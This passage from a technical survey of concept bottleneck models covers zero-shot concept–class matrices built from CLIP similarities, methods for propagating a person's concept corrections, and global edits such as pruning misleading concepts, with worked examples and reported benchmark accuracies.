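Even this comparison is unequal, because the trained models use CLIP's image networks, while U-F²-CBM uses networks already trained on ImageNet labels. The figures suggest that word similarities can do about as well as a fitted matrix when the image network has already been trained to recognize the classes.

The list of concepts affects accuracy too. Sammani and colleagues use the 20,000 most common English words, excluding the class names, their synonyms and broader terms (such as "fish" for "tiger shark"). Replacing these words with concepts written by a language model lowers the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 version from 79.3% to 76.4%.

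### Generating a class's profile from its name

U-F²-CBM uses a text encoder as it is. In MM-CBM, Shi and colleagues train a layer to convert CLIP's text embedding of any class name into a concept profile, a list with one value for each concept. A second trained layer produces the image's concept activations. A user can type in a new class name and immediately get a new column of the matrix.

The text layer learns from a separate sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which measures how similar each name or caption is to each concept. The image layer learns from an object detector, OWLv2, which marks the concepts it finds in a picture. Training also rewards correct classification, so images can influence the profiles. CLIP's parameters stay fixed.

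When Shi and colleagues train the layers on labelled images from the dataset they test on, MM-CBM is on average 3.9 points less accurate than a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features. With five concepts per score, it averages 71.1% accuracy over four datasets, against 68.6% for the best earlier concept bottleneck model, though it is less accurate on CUB, at 58.8% against 60.4%.

In zero-shot transfer, they train the layers once, on a large collection of captioned images called CC12M, with a fixed list of 15,000 general concepts. The model then receives only the class names of each new dataset. Its average accuracy over seven datasets is 9.8 points lower than CLIP's, but the gap varies widely:

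| Dataset | CLIP | MM-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes) | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 66.1% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.5% | 76.6% |
| CUB | 62.3% | 36.3% |

Shi and colleagues suggest that the general list may lack the attributes that distinguish similar birds. CLIP can compare a photograph with a species name directly, whereas MM-CBM has to express both through the 15,000 concepts and loses whatever they don't cover. They also trained a version of the model on unlabeled images from the test domain, using CLIP's predictions as targets, and it reached 61.7% on CUB. This result is compatible with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because this version had also trained on bird photographs. Other concept-based models do even worse on CUB in zero-shot transfer, with 16.2% for LaBo and 25.0% for ALBM.

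### Two other ways to use CLIP

Ozdemir and colleagues train a single matrix, A, with a column for each concept. Their method, EZPC, multiplies both the image's CLIP embedding v and the class name's embedding t by A, and compares the results:

score = (vA) · (tA) = vAAᵀtᵀ

In EZPC, AAᵀ replaces the Gram matrix. The columns of A start as the CLIP embeddings of the concept names. Training adjusts them to reproduce CLIP's class probabilities while keeping them close to their starting values. It uses images but not their true labels. Ozdemir and colleagues withhold a fifth of the classes during training and report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. EZPC's harmonic mean is 46.5% on CUB, against 47.4% for CLIP, and 48.1% on ImageNet, against 53.0%.

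The two goals conflict. When Ozdemir and colleagues put much more weight on reproducing CLIP, accuracy rose slightly, but "a radiator cap" appeared among the main reasons for classifying a bird as an indigo bunting.

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, train no network at all. Their model, Z-CBM, draws on a bank of about 5 million phrases from image captions. For each photograph, it retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to the image's, then looks for a small set of weights w that rebuilds the image's embedding v from the phrase embeddings c₁, c₂ and so on:

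minimise: ‖v − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)‖² + constant × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Z-CBM predicts the class whose name is most similar to the rebuilt embedding. Each phrase contributes its weight times its similarity to the class name to that class's score, so word similarities again serve as the concept–class matrix. Z-CBM differs from U-F²-CBM in its activations. If "maned" and "shaggy" have the same embedding, U-F²-CBM counts both in full, whereas Z-CBM's regression splits one weight between them or drops one.

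Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Z-CBM averages 54.3% over 12 datasets, compared with 53.7% for CLIP alone. Concept bottleneck models trained on labelled images from the same datasets reach 74% to 76%. Z-CBM's score also depends on the vocabulary. On ImageNet, it scores 59.2% with about 4,000 concepts written by GPT-3 and 62.7% with the full bank.

When Ozdemir and colleagues ran Z-CBM themselves, it came close to CLIP on photographs of places but reached only 18.9% on CUB, compared with CLIP's 47.4%. They used a different CLIP network and test procedure, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

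Z-CBM's agreement with CLIP is also weak evidence that its phrases describe the image, because any sufficiently varied set of phrases can closely rebuild an embedding. A fitted matrix can work with random concepts for much the same reason. In a more direct test, with the 312 annotated bird attributes as its phrase bank, Z-CBM identified concepts with 60.5% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a model trained on concept annotations.

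### Is similarity between words evidence about images?

Two words can have similar embeddings because people often mention the things together, even if seeing one of them in a photograph does little to help identify the photograph's class. Shi and colleagues traced one such error in MM-CBM, which labelled pictures of barber chairs "barbershop", partly because of the concept "a customer". An image's activation for "a customer" is the same whichever class the model compares it with, so the difference had to come from the class profiles. The sentence encoder used in training gave "a customer" a similarity of 0.3618 to "barbershop" and 0.3070 to "barber chair".

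This makes sense as a fact about language, since shops have customers. But a photograph of a barber chair may well show a customer sitting in it, and the extra points then go to the wrong class. When Shi and colleagues gave both classes the same value for "a customer", five predictions in a sample of 100 images became correct and two became wrong. The test was small and covered only one concept, but it shows that the bias remained after training on images.

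Words with several meanings cause cruder errors. In U-F²-CBM, the class "drake", a male duck, is linked to "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician. Sammani and colleagues estimate that such associations make up only about 0.01% of the score and note that "duck" is still among the top concepts. A more specific name can help. In MM-CBM, the query "crane, the animal" retrieves the bird rather than the machine.

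EZPC has a related fault. Its main concepts for one picture of the sea include "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", neither of which is visible. A user who sees these concepts may try to correct one that the model inferred from the whole scene.

A stricter test uses word similarities without training anything to fit them. Before training, EZPC's formula is the same kind of product as U-F²-CBM's, with CLIP embeddings throughout. According to the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, this untrained version scores 1.3% on the seen classes and 0% on the unseen ones in a set of 100 ImageNet classes, about what guessing would achieve. Training raises these scores to 67.4% and 69.0%.

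The supplement's explanation is that the raw concept embeddings do not preserve CLIP's pattern of similarities. It also reports that pairs of concept names have an average cosine similarity of 0.69, with little variation. If class names behave the same way, each row of the untrained matrix has nearly equal entries, so it barely affects the margins between classes.

U-F²-CBM avoids this failure on ImageNet, where its added network has learned to place images near the right class names. It does much worse with unfamiliar names. Sammani and colleagues tested it on 140 photographs, half labelled "waterbird" and half "landbird", and all five versions they report scored between 53% and 54%, barely above chance. They attribute this to a tendency to classify by the background. Whatever the cause, two meaningful class names and a list of relevant concepts were not enough to make a useful classifier.

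### Labels, accuracy and ease of inspection

The ImageNet accuracy figures below come from different image networks and test procedures, so each can be compared only with the other figure in its row.

| Source of the matrix | What it requires | Accuracy | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted layer | Labelled images of every class | 79.5%, against 79.3% for U-F²-CBM | A few entries per class, if sparse |
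| Expert table | A judgement for every entry | No figure | Every entry, as a factual claim |
| U-F²-CBM | A trained classifier and unlabelled images | 79.3%, against 79.5% for the best fitted layer | Up to 20 million similarities |
| MM-CBM, zero-shot | Captioned images and an object detector | 66.1%, against 75.3% for CLIP | A profile for each class name |
| EZPC | Unlabelled images | 48.1%, against 53.0% for CLIP | One matrix, with many concepts active at once |
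| Z-CBM | CLIP and a bank of phrases | 62.7%, against 61.9% for CLIP | A different set of phrases for every image |

When labelled images are available, skipping the fitting step improves accuracy little or not at all. Z-CBM is about 20 points behind the trained models on average, and U-F²-CBM keeps up with them only because its image network was already trained on labels. Methods based on names are more useful when classes change often or have no labelled images, although MM-CBM's result on CUB suggests they may be less reliable when classes differ in fine detail.

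Speed also matters if a person is waiting for the result of a correction. Ozdemir and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds per image for EZPC, almost the same as for CLIP alone, and 542 for Z-CBM, which must search its phrase bank and solve a new regression for each image.

An expert table is the easiest to check, because each entry records a fact, such as whether zebras have stripes. A similarity of 0.3618 between "a customer" and "barbershop" is just as visible, but no fact about barbershops determines what the number should be. Shi and colleagues found the fault only by comparing this number with the value for "barber chair" after the model had made a mistake.

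## How can correcting one concept correct others?

When a person raises "stripes" to 1, the zebra model still has "plain coat" at 0.6, although no animal is both striped and plain. She could correct "plain coat" too, but correcting each concept by hand is tedious when there are a hundred of them. Propagation reduces this work by updating the concepts she did not touch based on those she corrected.

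A concept–concept matrix, R, is a simple way to carry a correction from one concept to others. It has a row and a column for each concept, and the entry in row j and column k is the amount by which concept k changes when a person raises concept j by 1. Each concept has an entry of 1 with itself. Suppose that stripes and plain coat have an entry of −0.5 with each other and that all other entries are 0. Raising stripes from 0.3 to 1 is a change of 0.7, so plain coat changes by −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35, from 0.6 to 0.25. "Horse" now scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.4, while "zebra" scores 2.9 as before. "Zebra" leads by 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 without R.

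If δ is the list of changes that the person makes, with a zero for every concept she leaves alone, the new class scores are

s′ = s + δRW

The product RW has a row for each concept and a column for each class, so it works the same way as W. The stripes row is (0, 2, 0) in W and (−1, 2, 0) in RW, because raising stripes by one unit now also lowers plain coat by half a unit, and each unit of plain coat adds 2 points to "horse". The flip condition now uses the RW row, where the entries for "zebra" and "horse" differ by 3 instead of 2, so stripes has to rise by more than 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 for "zebra" to win, down from 0.3.

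### Holding corrected values fixed

A program could instead multiply the whole edited list of activations by R, much as a fuzzy cognitive map does. Plain coat then falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. But stripes also falls, to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, because plain coat now influences it.

| | Stripes | Plain coat | Horse | Zebra | Zebra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No propagation | 1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
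| R applied to the change | 1 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| R applied to the whole list | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The person was certain about the stripes and wrote in 1, but the multiplication reduced this to 0.7 because of the plain-coat activation, which her correction had just cast doubt on. Multiplying the whole list also affects photographs that nobody has corrected. With the original activations, stripes would drop from 0.3 to 0 and plain coat from 0.6 to 0.45, and "horse" would lead by 0.9 points instead of 0.6.

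It is therefore better to propagate only the changes and to leave every value the person supplied as it is. For a concept k that she did not correct, the new activation is

c_k + the sum of d_j × R_jk over all corrected concepts j

where d_j is the change she made to concept j. Without the rule about supplied values, correcting stripes to 1 and plain coat to 0 would push them to 1.3 and −0.35, because each correction would also act on the other. Concepts that she did not correct can leave the range from 0 to 1 as well, and the program has to cut them off at the limits.

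The sum also double-counts overlapping concepts. If the model also had a concept "banded" that meant almost the same as "striped", with its own entry of −0.5 for plain coat, correcting both would lower plain coat twice, though the second correction adds almost no information. Avoiding this requires accounting for how the corrected concepts relate to each other.

### Counting which concepts occur together

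Annotated training images are an obvious source for the entries. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* defines a co-occurrence matrix M, in which each entry is the share of images with concept i that also have concept j:

M_ij = P(c_j = 1 | c_i = 1)

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 60 show animals with hooves and 10 show striped animals, all of them hoofed. The entry from stripes to hooves is 10/10 = 1, and the entry from hooves to stripes is 10/60 ≈ 0.17. Stripes are therefore much stronger evidence of hooves than hooves are of stripes.

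M cannot take the place of R directly. Its entries are never negative, so a pair of concepts that exclude each other gets 0, the value that R uses for unrelated pairs. An entry of 0.3 is also ambiguous. It counts in favour of a concept that 10% of all images have, and against one that 60% have. Subtracting a second frequency solves both problems:

R_jk = P(c_k = 1 | c_j = 1) − P(c_k = 1 | c_j = 0)

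If no striped animal in the data has a plain coat but half of the unstriped ones do, the entry from stripes to plain coat is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, as in the example.

The algorithm in the paper uses similarity between concepts rather than matrix multiplication. It represents each concept as a list of zeros and ones, with one number per training image, so concepts found in the same images have similar lists. For each concept the person did not correct, the program finds the corrected concepts with the most similar lists, averages the values the person gave them, and uses that average in place of the model's prediction.

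This can fail badly when only a few concepts have been corrected. If stripes is the only corrected concept, it is the nearest one to all the others. The program then sets hooves, plain coat and long neck to 1 too, and all three classes tie at 3 points. A variant in the appendix guards against this by blending the average with the model's own prediction. According to the description, the average should count for more when the concepts are more similar, but the printed formula does the reverse. Under the described rule, plain coat would stay at 0.6, because it never occurs together with stripes and their similarity is 0. The method can therefore use the fact that two concepts occur together, but not that they exclude each other. This matters less in the paper's CUB experiments, where the simulated person corrects whole groups of mutually exclusive concepts at once.

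On CUB, the algorithm made corrections more effective when the person had corrected between 20% and 80% of the groups. Below that range it had too little information to work with, and above it there was little left to improve. With the algorithm, a model trained for 50 passes through the data was more accurate than one trained for 100 passes without it. On chest x-rays, the researchers could not train a model that benefited from corrections at all.

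They also tried taking similarities from trained networks instead of from annotations. One version used the concept vectors learned by a CEM. Another used TCAV, which finds the direction in a network's inner activations that best separates images with a concept from images without it. Both were unstable. When the researchers retrained the CEM from a different random start, only 3% of each concept's three nearest neighbours on CUB stayed the same, and for TCAV only 1% did. Propagating corrections through these similarities lowered accuracy by up to 10% compared with not propagating them.

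### Errors in the recorded relations

A matrix entry may be wrong because of chance, especially if few images contain the concept. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* includes a theorem about such errors. Suppose a program predicts each uncorrected concept from the one corrected concept with the highest entry, and that random noise with standard deviation ε affects every entry. The noise may lift a rival above the concept that is really best. If the rival's true entry is lower by g, the expected loss from that rival is at most

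g × Φ(−g / (√2 × ε))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The full bound adds this up over all rivals and all uncorrected concepts.

This version corrects two errors in the published one. The published statement subtracts the entries in the wrong order, which makes the bound negative. Its proof adds noise to only one of the two entries being compared, which leaves out the √2. The theorem also treats M_ij as the chance of predicting i correctly from j, but by the paper's definition that chance is M_ji. For hooves and stripes, confusing the two would give 1 instead of 0.17.

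The corrected bound explains why small errors do little harm. With ε at 0.1, a rival that is worse by 0.01 wins 47% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.01. A rival that is worse by 0.5 would cause a much larger loss, but it wins only about once in 5,000 cases. The expected loss from any single rival peaks at about 0.024, when the rival is worse by roughly 0.1, though losses from many rivals can still add up.

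The theorem does not cover systematic errors, which can be much larger. Suppose the annotators of the zebra data had marked every coat without spots as "plain", including striped ones. All striped animals would then have a plain coat, along with half of the unstriped ones, and the entry would be 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 instead of −0.5. Correcting stripes would now raise plain coat by 0.35, to 0.95. "Zebra" would lead "horse" by 0.1 (2.9 to 2.8), compared with 0.8 without propagation. With an entry of 0.58, plain coat would reach its upper limit of 1 and the two classes would tie at 2.9, even though the person's correction was right.

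### Relations in a covariance matrix

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a solution to near-duplicates. Its model, SCBM, predicts a joint normal distribution over the raw scores of all concepts, rather than a single raw score for each. The distribution has a list of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each score, which measures the model's uncertainty about that score. The other entries are covariances, which are positive if two scores tend to be too high or too low together and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

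When a person corrects the concepts in a set S, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new means of all the others:

new μ_rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ × (η′_S − μ_S)

Here η′_S contains the raw scores that represent the corrections, Σ_S,S contains the variances and covariances of the corrected concepts, and Σ_rest,S contains their covariances with the others. For a single corrected concept j, the formula is simply

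new μ_k = μ_k + (covariance of j and k / variance of j) × change in j

The fraction has the same role as the entry R_jk. It need not equal R_kj, because the two concepts may have different variances.

For the zebra, probabilities of 0.3 for stripes and 0.6 for plain coat correspond to raw scores of −0.85 and 0.41. If stripes have a variance of 2 and a covariance of −1 with plain coat, the fraction is −0.5. If the person confirms the stripes and the program sets their probability to 0.95, their raw score rises by 3.79, to 2.94. The raw score of plain coat then falls by half as much, to −1.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18.

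We can now add "banded", which also has a variance of 2 and a covariance of −1 with plain coat. Its covariance with "striped" is 1.9. Because of the inverse matrix in the formula, the factor for both "striped" and "banded" is now −1 / (2 + 1.9) = −0.26 instead of −0.5. Raising both by one unit therefore lowers plain coat by 0.51, almost the same as raising "striped" alone did before, whereas using R would have lowered it by 1.

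The result depends on which raw score stands for "present". If the program used the score for a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the probability of plain coat would fall to 0.03 instead of 0.18. In the paper, a correction must always move the score towards the truth, but not so far that it overwhelms the model's predictions for the other concepts. The program therefore moves the score in the right direction to the edge of a 99% confidence region, the range of values that are plausible under the model. For one concept, this edge lies 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. The raw score of stripes would rise by 3.64, to 2.80, and the probability of plain coat would fall to 0.20. The program uses this score only to update the other concepts. The label predictor receives a value of exactly 1 for stripes, as the person specified.

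SCBM's concept predictor, covariance matrix and label predictor are trained together on images with concept and class labels, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary relations between concepts. The matrix can be global, meaning the same for every image, or the network can predict one for each image. A person can study the global matrix as a summary of the model's relations between concepts. But the per-image version was more accurate on CUB before any correction (69.9% against 68.2%), and it responded better to corrections on both image collections in the main experiments.

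An earlier design by Havasi and colleagues (2022) predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and all the concepts before it. This also captures relations between concepts, but it took about 15 times as long as SCBM to evaluate the CUB test images.

### Adding a covariance matrix to a finished model

Hoffmann and colleagues add the covariance matrix to a concept bottleneck model that has already been trained, and call the result a PSCBM. They freeze the original model, use its raw scores as the means, and train only a small module that predicts Σ. Training still requires concept and class labels, but switching off the module restores the original model's exact predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues see this as an advantage in medicine, where a regulator may have approved the original model.

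They compared the models on CUB, correcting the most uncertain concepts first. They summarised the results by the area under the curve of class accuracy against the number of corrections, scaled to a maximum of 1. The figures below are for global covariance matrices.

| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.4% | 0.9551 | 7,204 s |
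| SCBM | 65.5% | 0.9671 | 8,134 s |
| PSCBM | 68.4% | 0.9680 | 740 s, plus the ordinary model |
| PSCBM trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.9704 | 14,084 s, plus the ordinary model |

The differences in area look small because the curves flatten after many corrections. A PSCBM gets about the same area as an SCBM with a tenth of the additional training, but the SCBM gains more from the first few corrections, which a busy person is most likely to make. The version trained with simulated corrections has the largest area, but its module takes longer to train than an entire SCBM.

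Propagation did not help in every setting. When the inserted values were probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, the SCBM's area was 0.9453, lower than the ordinary model's. With Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, the PSCBM trained with simulated corrections reached only 0.9036. When Hoffmann and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, the best result for that PSCBM was 0.8851, against 0.8927 for the ordinary model, although their text describes the PSCBM as better. A badly chosen value does more damage in these models because it also affects other concepts.

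### Networks that learn the relations

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the matrix with a small neural network. It takes the list of corrected and predicted activations and returns a new value for every concept. The program then resets the concepts the person corrected to the values she supplied. The network can represent relations that no matrix can, for example that stripes and hooves together suggest a mane but neither does alone. However, unlike with a matrix, nobody can look up an entry to see why a concept changed.

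The network learns from simulated corrections. At each step, a program corrects one more concept or group of concepts, and training adjusts the network so that its output matches the true values of all the concepts. This training requires concept annotations. A developer can keep the original model frozen or train it together with the network.

On CUB, Singhi and colleagues needed to correct about 16 of the 28 concept groups to reach 93.9% accuracy, compared with about 24 without the network. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 attributes, they reached 98% accuracy after 12 corrections instead of 19. The benefit was small for celebrity portraits described by only eight concepts. The ordinary model stayed below 38% accuracy on these portraits even with every concept corrected, so better guesses about the uncorrected concepts could not help much. The network also adapts to the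 order of corrections used in training. When concepts were corrected in random order during testing, a network trained with random corrections did better than one trained on the most uncertain concepts first.

Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, return to an explicit matrix, but learn it during training. Their model treats the concepts as points in a graph, and an adjacency matrix records the strength of the connection between each pair. In a step known as message passing, every concept's activation becomes a weighted mixture of its own value and those of its neighbours:

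new activations = σ(Â × old activations)

Here Â is the adjacency matrix, rescaled after adding 1 to each diagonal entry, and σ is a non-linear function. The model has three such layers, each with its own matrix.

Multiplying the whole list by R also changes the values a person has corrected, which is a problem. Suppose a person has set "striped" to 1, "black and white" is at 0.2, and the connection between them is 0.5. After rescaling, each concept's own value has a weight of 2/3 and its neighbour's has a weight of 1/3. Without the non-linear function, one layer changes the activations to 0.73 and 0.47. Three layers with the same matrix would bring them to 0.61 and 0.59, making it hard to tell which one the person corrected. The label predictor is trained on mixed activations, so this doesn't necessarily make the predicted class less accurate. But the person can't be sure that the concept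 she set to 1 still counts as fully present when the model computes the class.

The image encoder stays frozen during training, while the adjacency matrices and the label predictor learn from class labels. Concept annotations are optional. Training also rewards graphs whose activations match their own image better than other images. Without any corrections, adding the graph to a model without concept annotations raised accuracy on CUB from 74.7% to 78.0%. In a model with annotations, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0%, but the concept activations became slightly worse at separating images with a concept from those without it. Higher class accuracy therefore does not prove that the graph made the concepts more correct.

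Xu and colleagues also report better results from interventions, but a person could not make the corrections they use in models without concept annotations, because these require knowing the right class beforehand. For each class, they compute the difference between the average activations of correctly and incorrectly classified images, then add it to the activations of every misclassified image of that class. Their experiments with concept annotations, on CUB and chest x-rays, are closer to real use because they correct individual misread concepts.

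They also tried a graph that needs no training, built from 50 pairs of closely related concepts listed by ChatGPT. The model reached 77.7% accuracy on CUB with this graph and 77.1% with the learned one. Connections drawn from written knowledge may therefore work as well as a fitted concept–concept matrix, at least for accuracy before corrections. The learned graph found some connections that the list lacked, such as one between "a loud, harsh cry" and "a raucous call".

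In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) train three networks to compute energies, numbers that are low when a network's two inputs fit together. One network compares the image with a class, another the image with the concepts, and the third the concepts with the class. After a correction, the program keeps the corrected concept fixed and searches for the other concepts and the class that minimise the weighted sum of the three energies. This search uses neither a matrix nor a single pass through a network. If "striped" is fixed at 1, for example, a combination of "plain coat" and "zebra" would have a high energy, so the search moves away from it.

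The three networks and the vectors that represent the concepts and classes all need training, on images labeled with both concepts and classes. The search must also run again after each correction. In tests by Xu, Weng and colleagues, the energy-based model did about as well as their graph model when the person corrected every concept, but worse when she corrected only a few. One possible reason is that one of the networks compares the image directly with the class, so the predicted class no longer depends on the concepts alone. If that network matches the image to "horse", a corrected concept has to outweigh that match.

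The CUB results for all these methods need some caution because Koh and colleagues' majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept values. The data therefore contain at most 200 different lists of these values. In principle, eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right list, which determines the other 104 concepts. Individual birds vary more than this. If a person corrects the wing colour of a juvenile, propagation may give it the crown and belly of an adult, and the test would count this as correct.

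### Is correlation enough?

All the relations so far are correlations, and whether this is a problem depends on what the person's edit means. If she corrects a misread concept, she is adding evidence about the same, unchanged animal, and the other concepts should be updated to fit that evidence. Conditioning on it, as SCBM does, is the right way to do this, even if neither concept causes the other.

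Even so, counts from the whole dataset can mislead, because they ignore what the image already shows. Suppose 95% of hoofed animals in the data have a mane, and a photograph shows a pony with a shorn mane standing in long grass. The model correctly gives the mane a probability of 0.05 but misses the hidden hooves. When a person corrects the hooves, a method based on co-occurrence raises the mane's probability too, although the mane is visibly missing. The update should depend on how strongly the two concepts are related once the model has taken the image into account. SCBM learns its covariances for this purpose, and if it predicts a separate covariance matrix for each image, it can make the connection between hooves and mane weak for this one.

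A person may also want to know what would happen if the animal itself changed. For example, a group might contain 50 horses and 50 zebras, with upright manes on 90% of the zebras and 10% of the horses. If she learns that an animal she has not seen clearly is striped, she can conclude that it is a zebra, and the probability that it has an upright mane rises from 50% to 90%. If she paints stripes on a horse, the probability stays at 10%. The data and the correlation are the same in both cases, but the painted stripes are not evidence of species because she caused them.

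A causal graph can represent this difference with arrows from species to stripes and from species to mane, but none from stripes to mane. To work out the effect of painting, a program removes the arrow into stripes, sets stripes to 1, and updates only what can be reached from stripes by following the remaining arrows, so the mane doesn't change. Plain coat must still change, because a coat painted with stripes is no longer plain.

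According to Xu, Weng and colleagues, C²BM, a 2025 model by De Felice and colleagues, builds a causal graph of this kind into the concept layer. The graph comes either from prior knowledge or from causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers the arrows from data. Xu and colleagues recommend their own learned graph when causal information is limited or uncertain, but their graph captures correlations, so it can't replace a causal one. Stripes and an upright mane would be just as strongly correlated if stripes caused the mane, if the mane caused stripes, or if both depended on the species.

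An ordinary concept bottleneck model also reverses the causal order, because it predicts an animal's species from its stripes, while in nature the species determines whether the animal has stripes. Setting stripes to 1 therefore gives "zebra" for both a misread zebra and a painted horse, and the −0.5 entry in R increases the lead of "zebra" in both cases.

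## Can a correction be made to last beyond one image?

Propagation spreads a correction to other concepts in the same image, but for the next image the model starts from its own predictions again. A person who wants a correction to last can edit the concept–class matrix instead. In the formula

s = cW + b

the concept predictor computes a new c for every image, while W and b stay the same. Raising the activation of concept j by d adds d × (row j of W) to the scores of one image. Raising the entry for concept j and class k by e adds

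c_j × e

to the score of class k on every image. The effect is largest where concept j is most active and zero where its activation is 0, and the other classes keep their scores. On an image where class k trails the leading class by a margin m, it takes the lead if c_j × e is greater than m.

The two edits correct different faults. Suppose all the zebras in the training data stood on dry grass, so the fitted matrix has a fifth row, "dry grass", with the entries (0, 2, 0). A photograph of a horse in a dry meadow has activations of 0.9 for hooves, 0.1 for stripes, 0.8 for plain coat, 0 for long neck and 0.9 for dry grass. "Zebra" wins by 2.9 to 2.5. The activations describe the picture correctly, so the fault is in the matrix. Setting the "dry grass" activation to 0 would make "horse" win, but that activation would then be wrong, and the model could make the same mistake with the next horse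 in a meadow. Changing the 2 in the matrix to 0 lowers the "zebra" score to 1.1 on this photograph and stops grass from raising it on any other.

### Pruning misleading concepts

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) calls such edits global, in contrast to local corrections of a single image. The method turns an existing image network into a concept bottleneck model. For each concept, it finds the direction in the network's features that separates 50 images with the concept from 50 without it, or uses CLIP's embedding of the concept's name as the direction. The concept's activation measures how far an image's features point in that direction. A sparse linear layer, fitted to labelled images, then computes the class scores from these activations.

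The researchers tested global edits in ten cases where a misleading cue accompanied one class during training but not in the test. In one case, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the tables in the test appeared with cats. Pruning sets the "dog" entry in the "table" column to 0. Since this reduces the total weight of the class, a second version also scales up the remaining positive entries until they add up to the original total. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on images from the test setting.

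Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6% with pruning, to 75.0% with pruning and rescaling, and to 85.9% with fine-tuning. Pruning and rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning without using any new images. Pruning alone was less dependable, lowering accuracy in three of the ten cases, including from 62% to 58% for keyboards. The individual pruning results in the appendix also average 67.7%, rather than the published 68.6%. The tests were small, with 50 images per class, so the 4-point drop for keyboards corresponds to two photographs.

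Three photographs show how pruning and rescaling can each help or harm the zebra model. The first is the horse in the meadow. The second is the zebra with faint stripes from the earlier examples, now with an activation of 0.9 for dry grass. The third is a giraffe on sand, its neck partly behind a tree, with activations of 0.9 for hooves, 0.1 for stripes, 0.1 for plain coat and 0.4 for long neck. The "zebra" column contains 1 for hooves, 2 for stripes and 2 for dry grass, a total of 5. Pruning the grass entry leaves a total of 3, so rescaling multiplies the other two entries by 5/3.

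| Photograph | Original matrix | After pruning | After pruning and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on dry grass | Zebra, 2.9 to 2.5 | Horse, 2.5 to 1.1 | Horse, 2.5 to 1.8 |
| Zebra on dry grass | Zebra, 3.3 to 2.1 | Horse, 2.1 to 1.5 | Zebra, 2.5 to 2.1 |
| Giraffe on sand | Giraffe, 1.7 to 1.1 | Giraffe, 1.7 to 1.1 | Zebra, 1.8 to 1.7 |

Pruning corrects the prediction for the horse, but the model then misclassifies the zebra, which it had recognised only because of the grass. Rescaling fixes this by giving more weight to the zebra's hooves and stripes. However, hooves now add 1.67 points per unit to "zebra" and only 1 to the other classes, so the model mistakes the giraffe for a zebra, even though there is no grass in that picture.

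When activations lie between 0 and 1, removing a positive entry cannot raise the class's score. In a post-hoc model, activations can be negative, so the "dog" entry may lower the "table" score of an image that shows a table but no dog. Pruning that entry then raises the score.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid model, which adds a second path from the network's features directly to the class scores. The second path makes the model more accurate before any edit, but pruning and rescaling gained only 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 without it. Information about the dog can still reach the class scores through this path, which no concept entry controls.

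### Can people find the misleading concepts?

In these ten cases, the researchers knew which concept to remove because they had planted the cue. They then ran a user study to test whether people could choose without that knowledge. Thirty volunteers, from a target audience of machine-learning practitioners and researchers, each edited models for nine new cases. For each model, participants saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive entries for the affected class. They were asked to remove any concepts that might prevent the model from working well on new images, and saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine cases. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per case.

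The study compared the participants' choices with those of two automatic methods. Random pruning removed the same number of concepts from the same list of ten. Greedy pruning used test images to find the concepts whose removal helped most, so it indicates roughly how much a participant could have gained. In the table, the figures for all five classes are averages of the paper's results for each case.

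| | Affected class | All five classes |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the test setting | 82.4% | 79.9% |

Participants achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning on the affected class, while random pruning made the model slightly worse, so the choice of concepts mattered. Over all five classes, the participants' models were more accurate than the fine-tuned ones. A gain of 9.9 points in one of five equally large classes would by itself raise overall accuracy by 2.0 points. The actual increase was 1.9, so pruning hardly affected the other four classes. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on those classes by 5 to 6 points on average.

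All 30 participants improved accuracy on average over the nine cases, but only eight improved it in every case. For keyboards that had always appeared with cats in training, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, but for televisions that had appeared with fireplaces, it rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Even greedy pruning reached just 48.3% for the televisions, compared with 88.0% for fine-tuning, so removing concepts from the list could not have solved that problem. The participants had an easier task than many real users would, since the classes were everyday objects and each model had a planted fault. A misleading concept in a model for skin cancer might be much harder to spot.

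### Editing a class's profile

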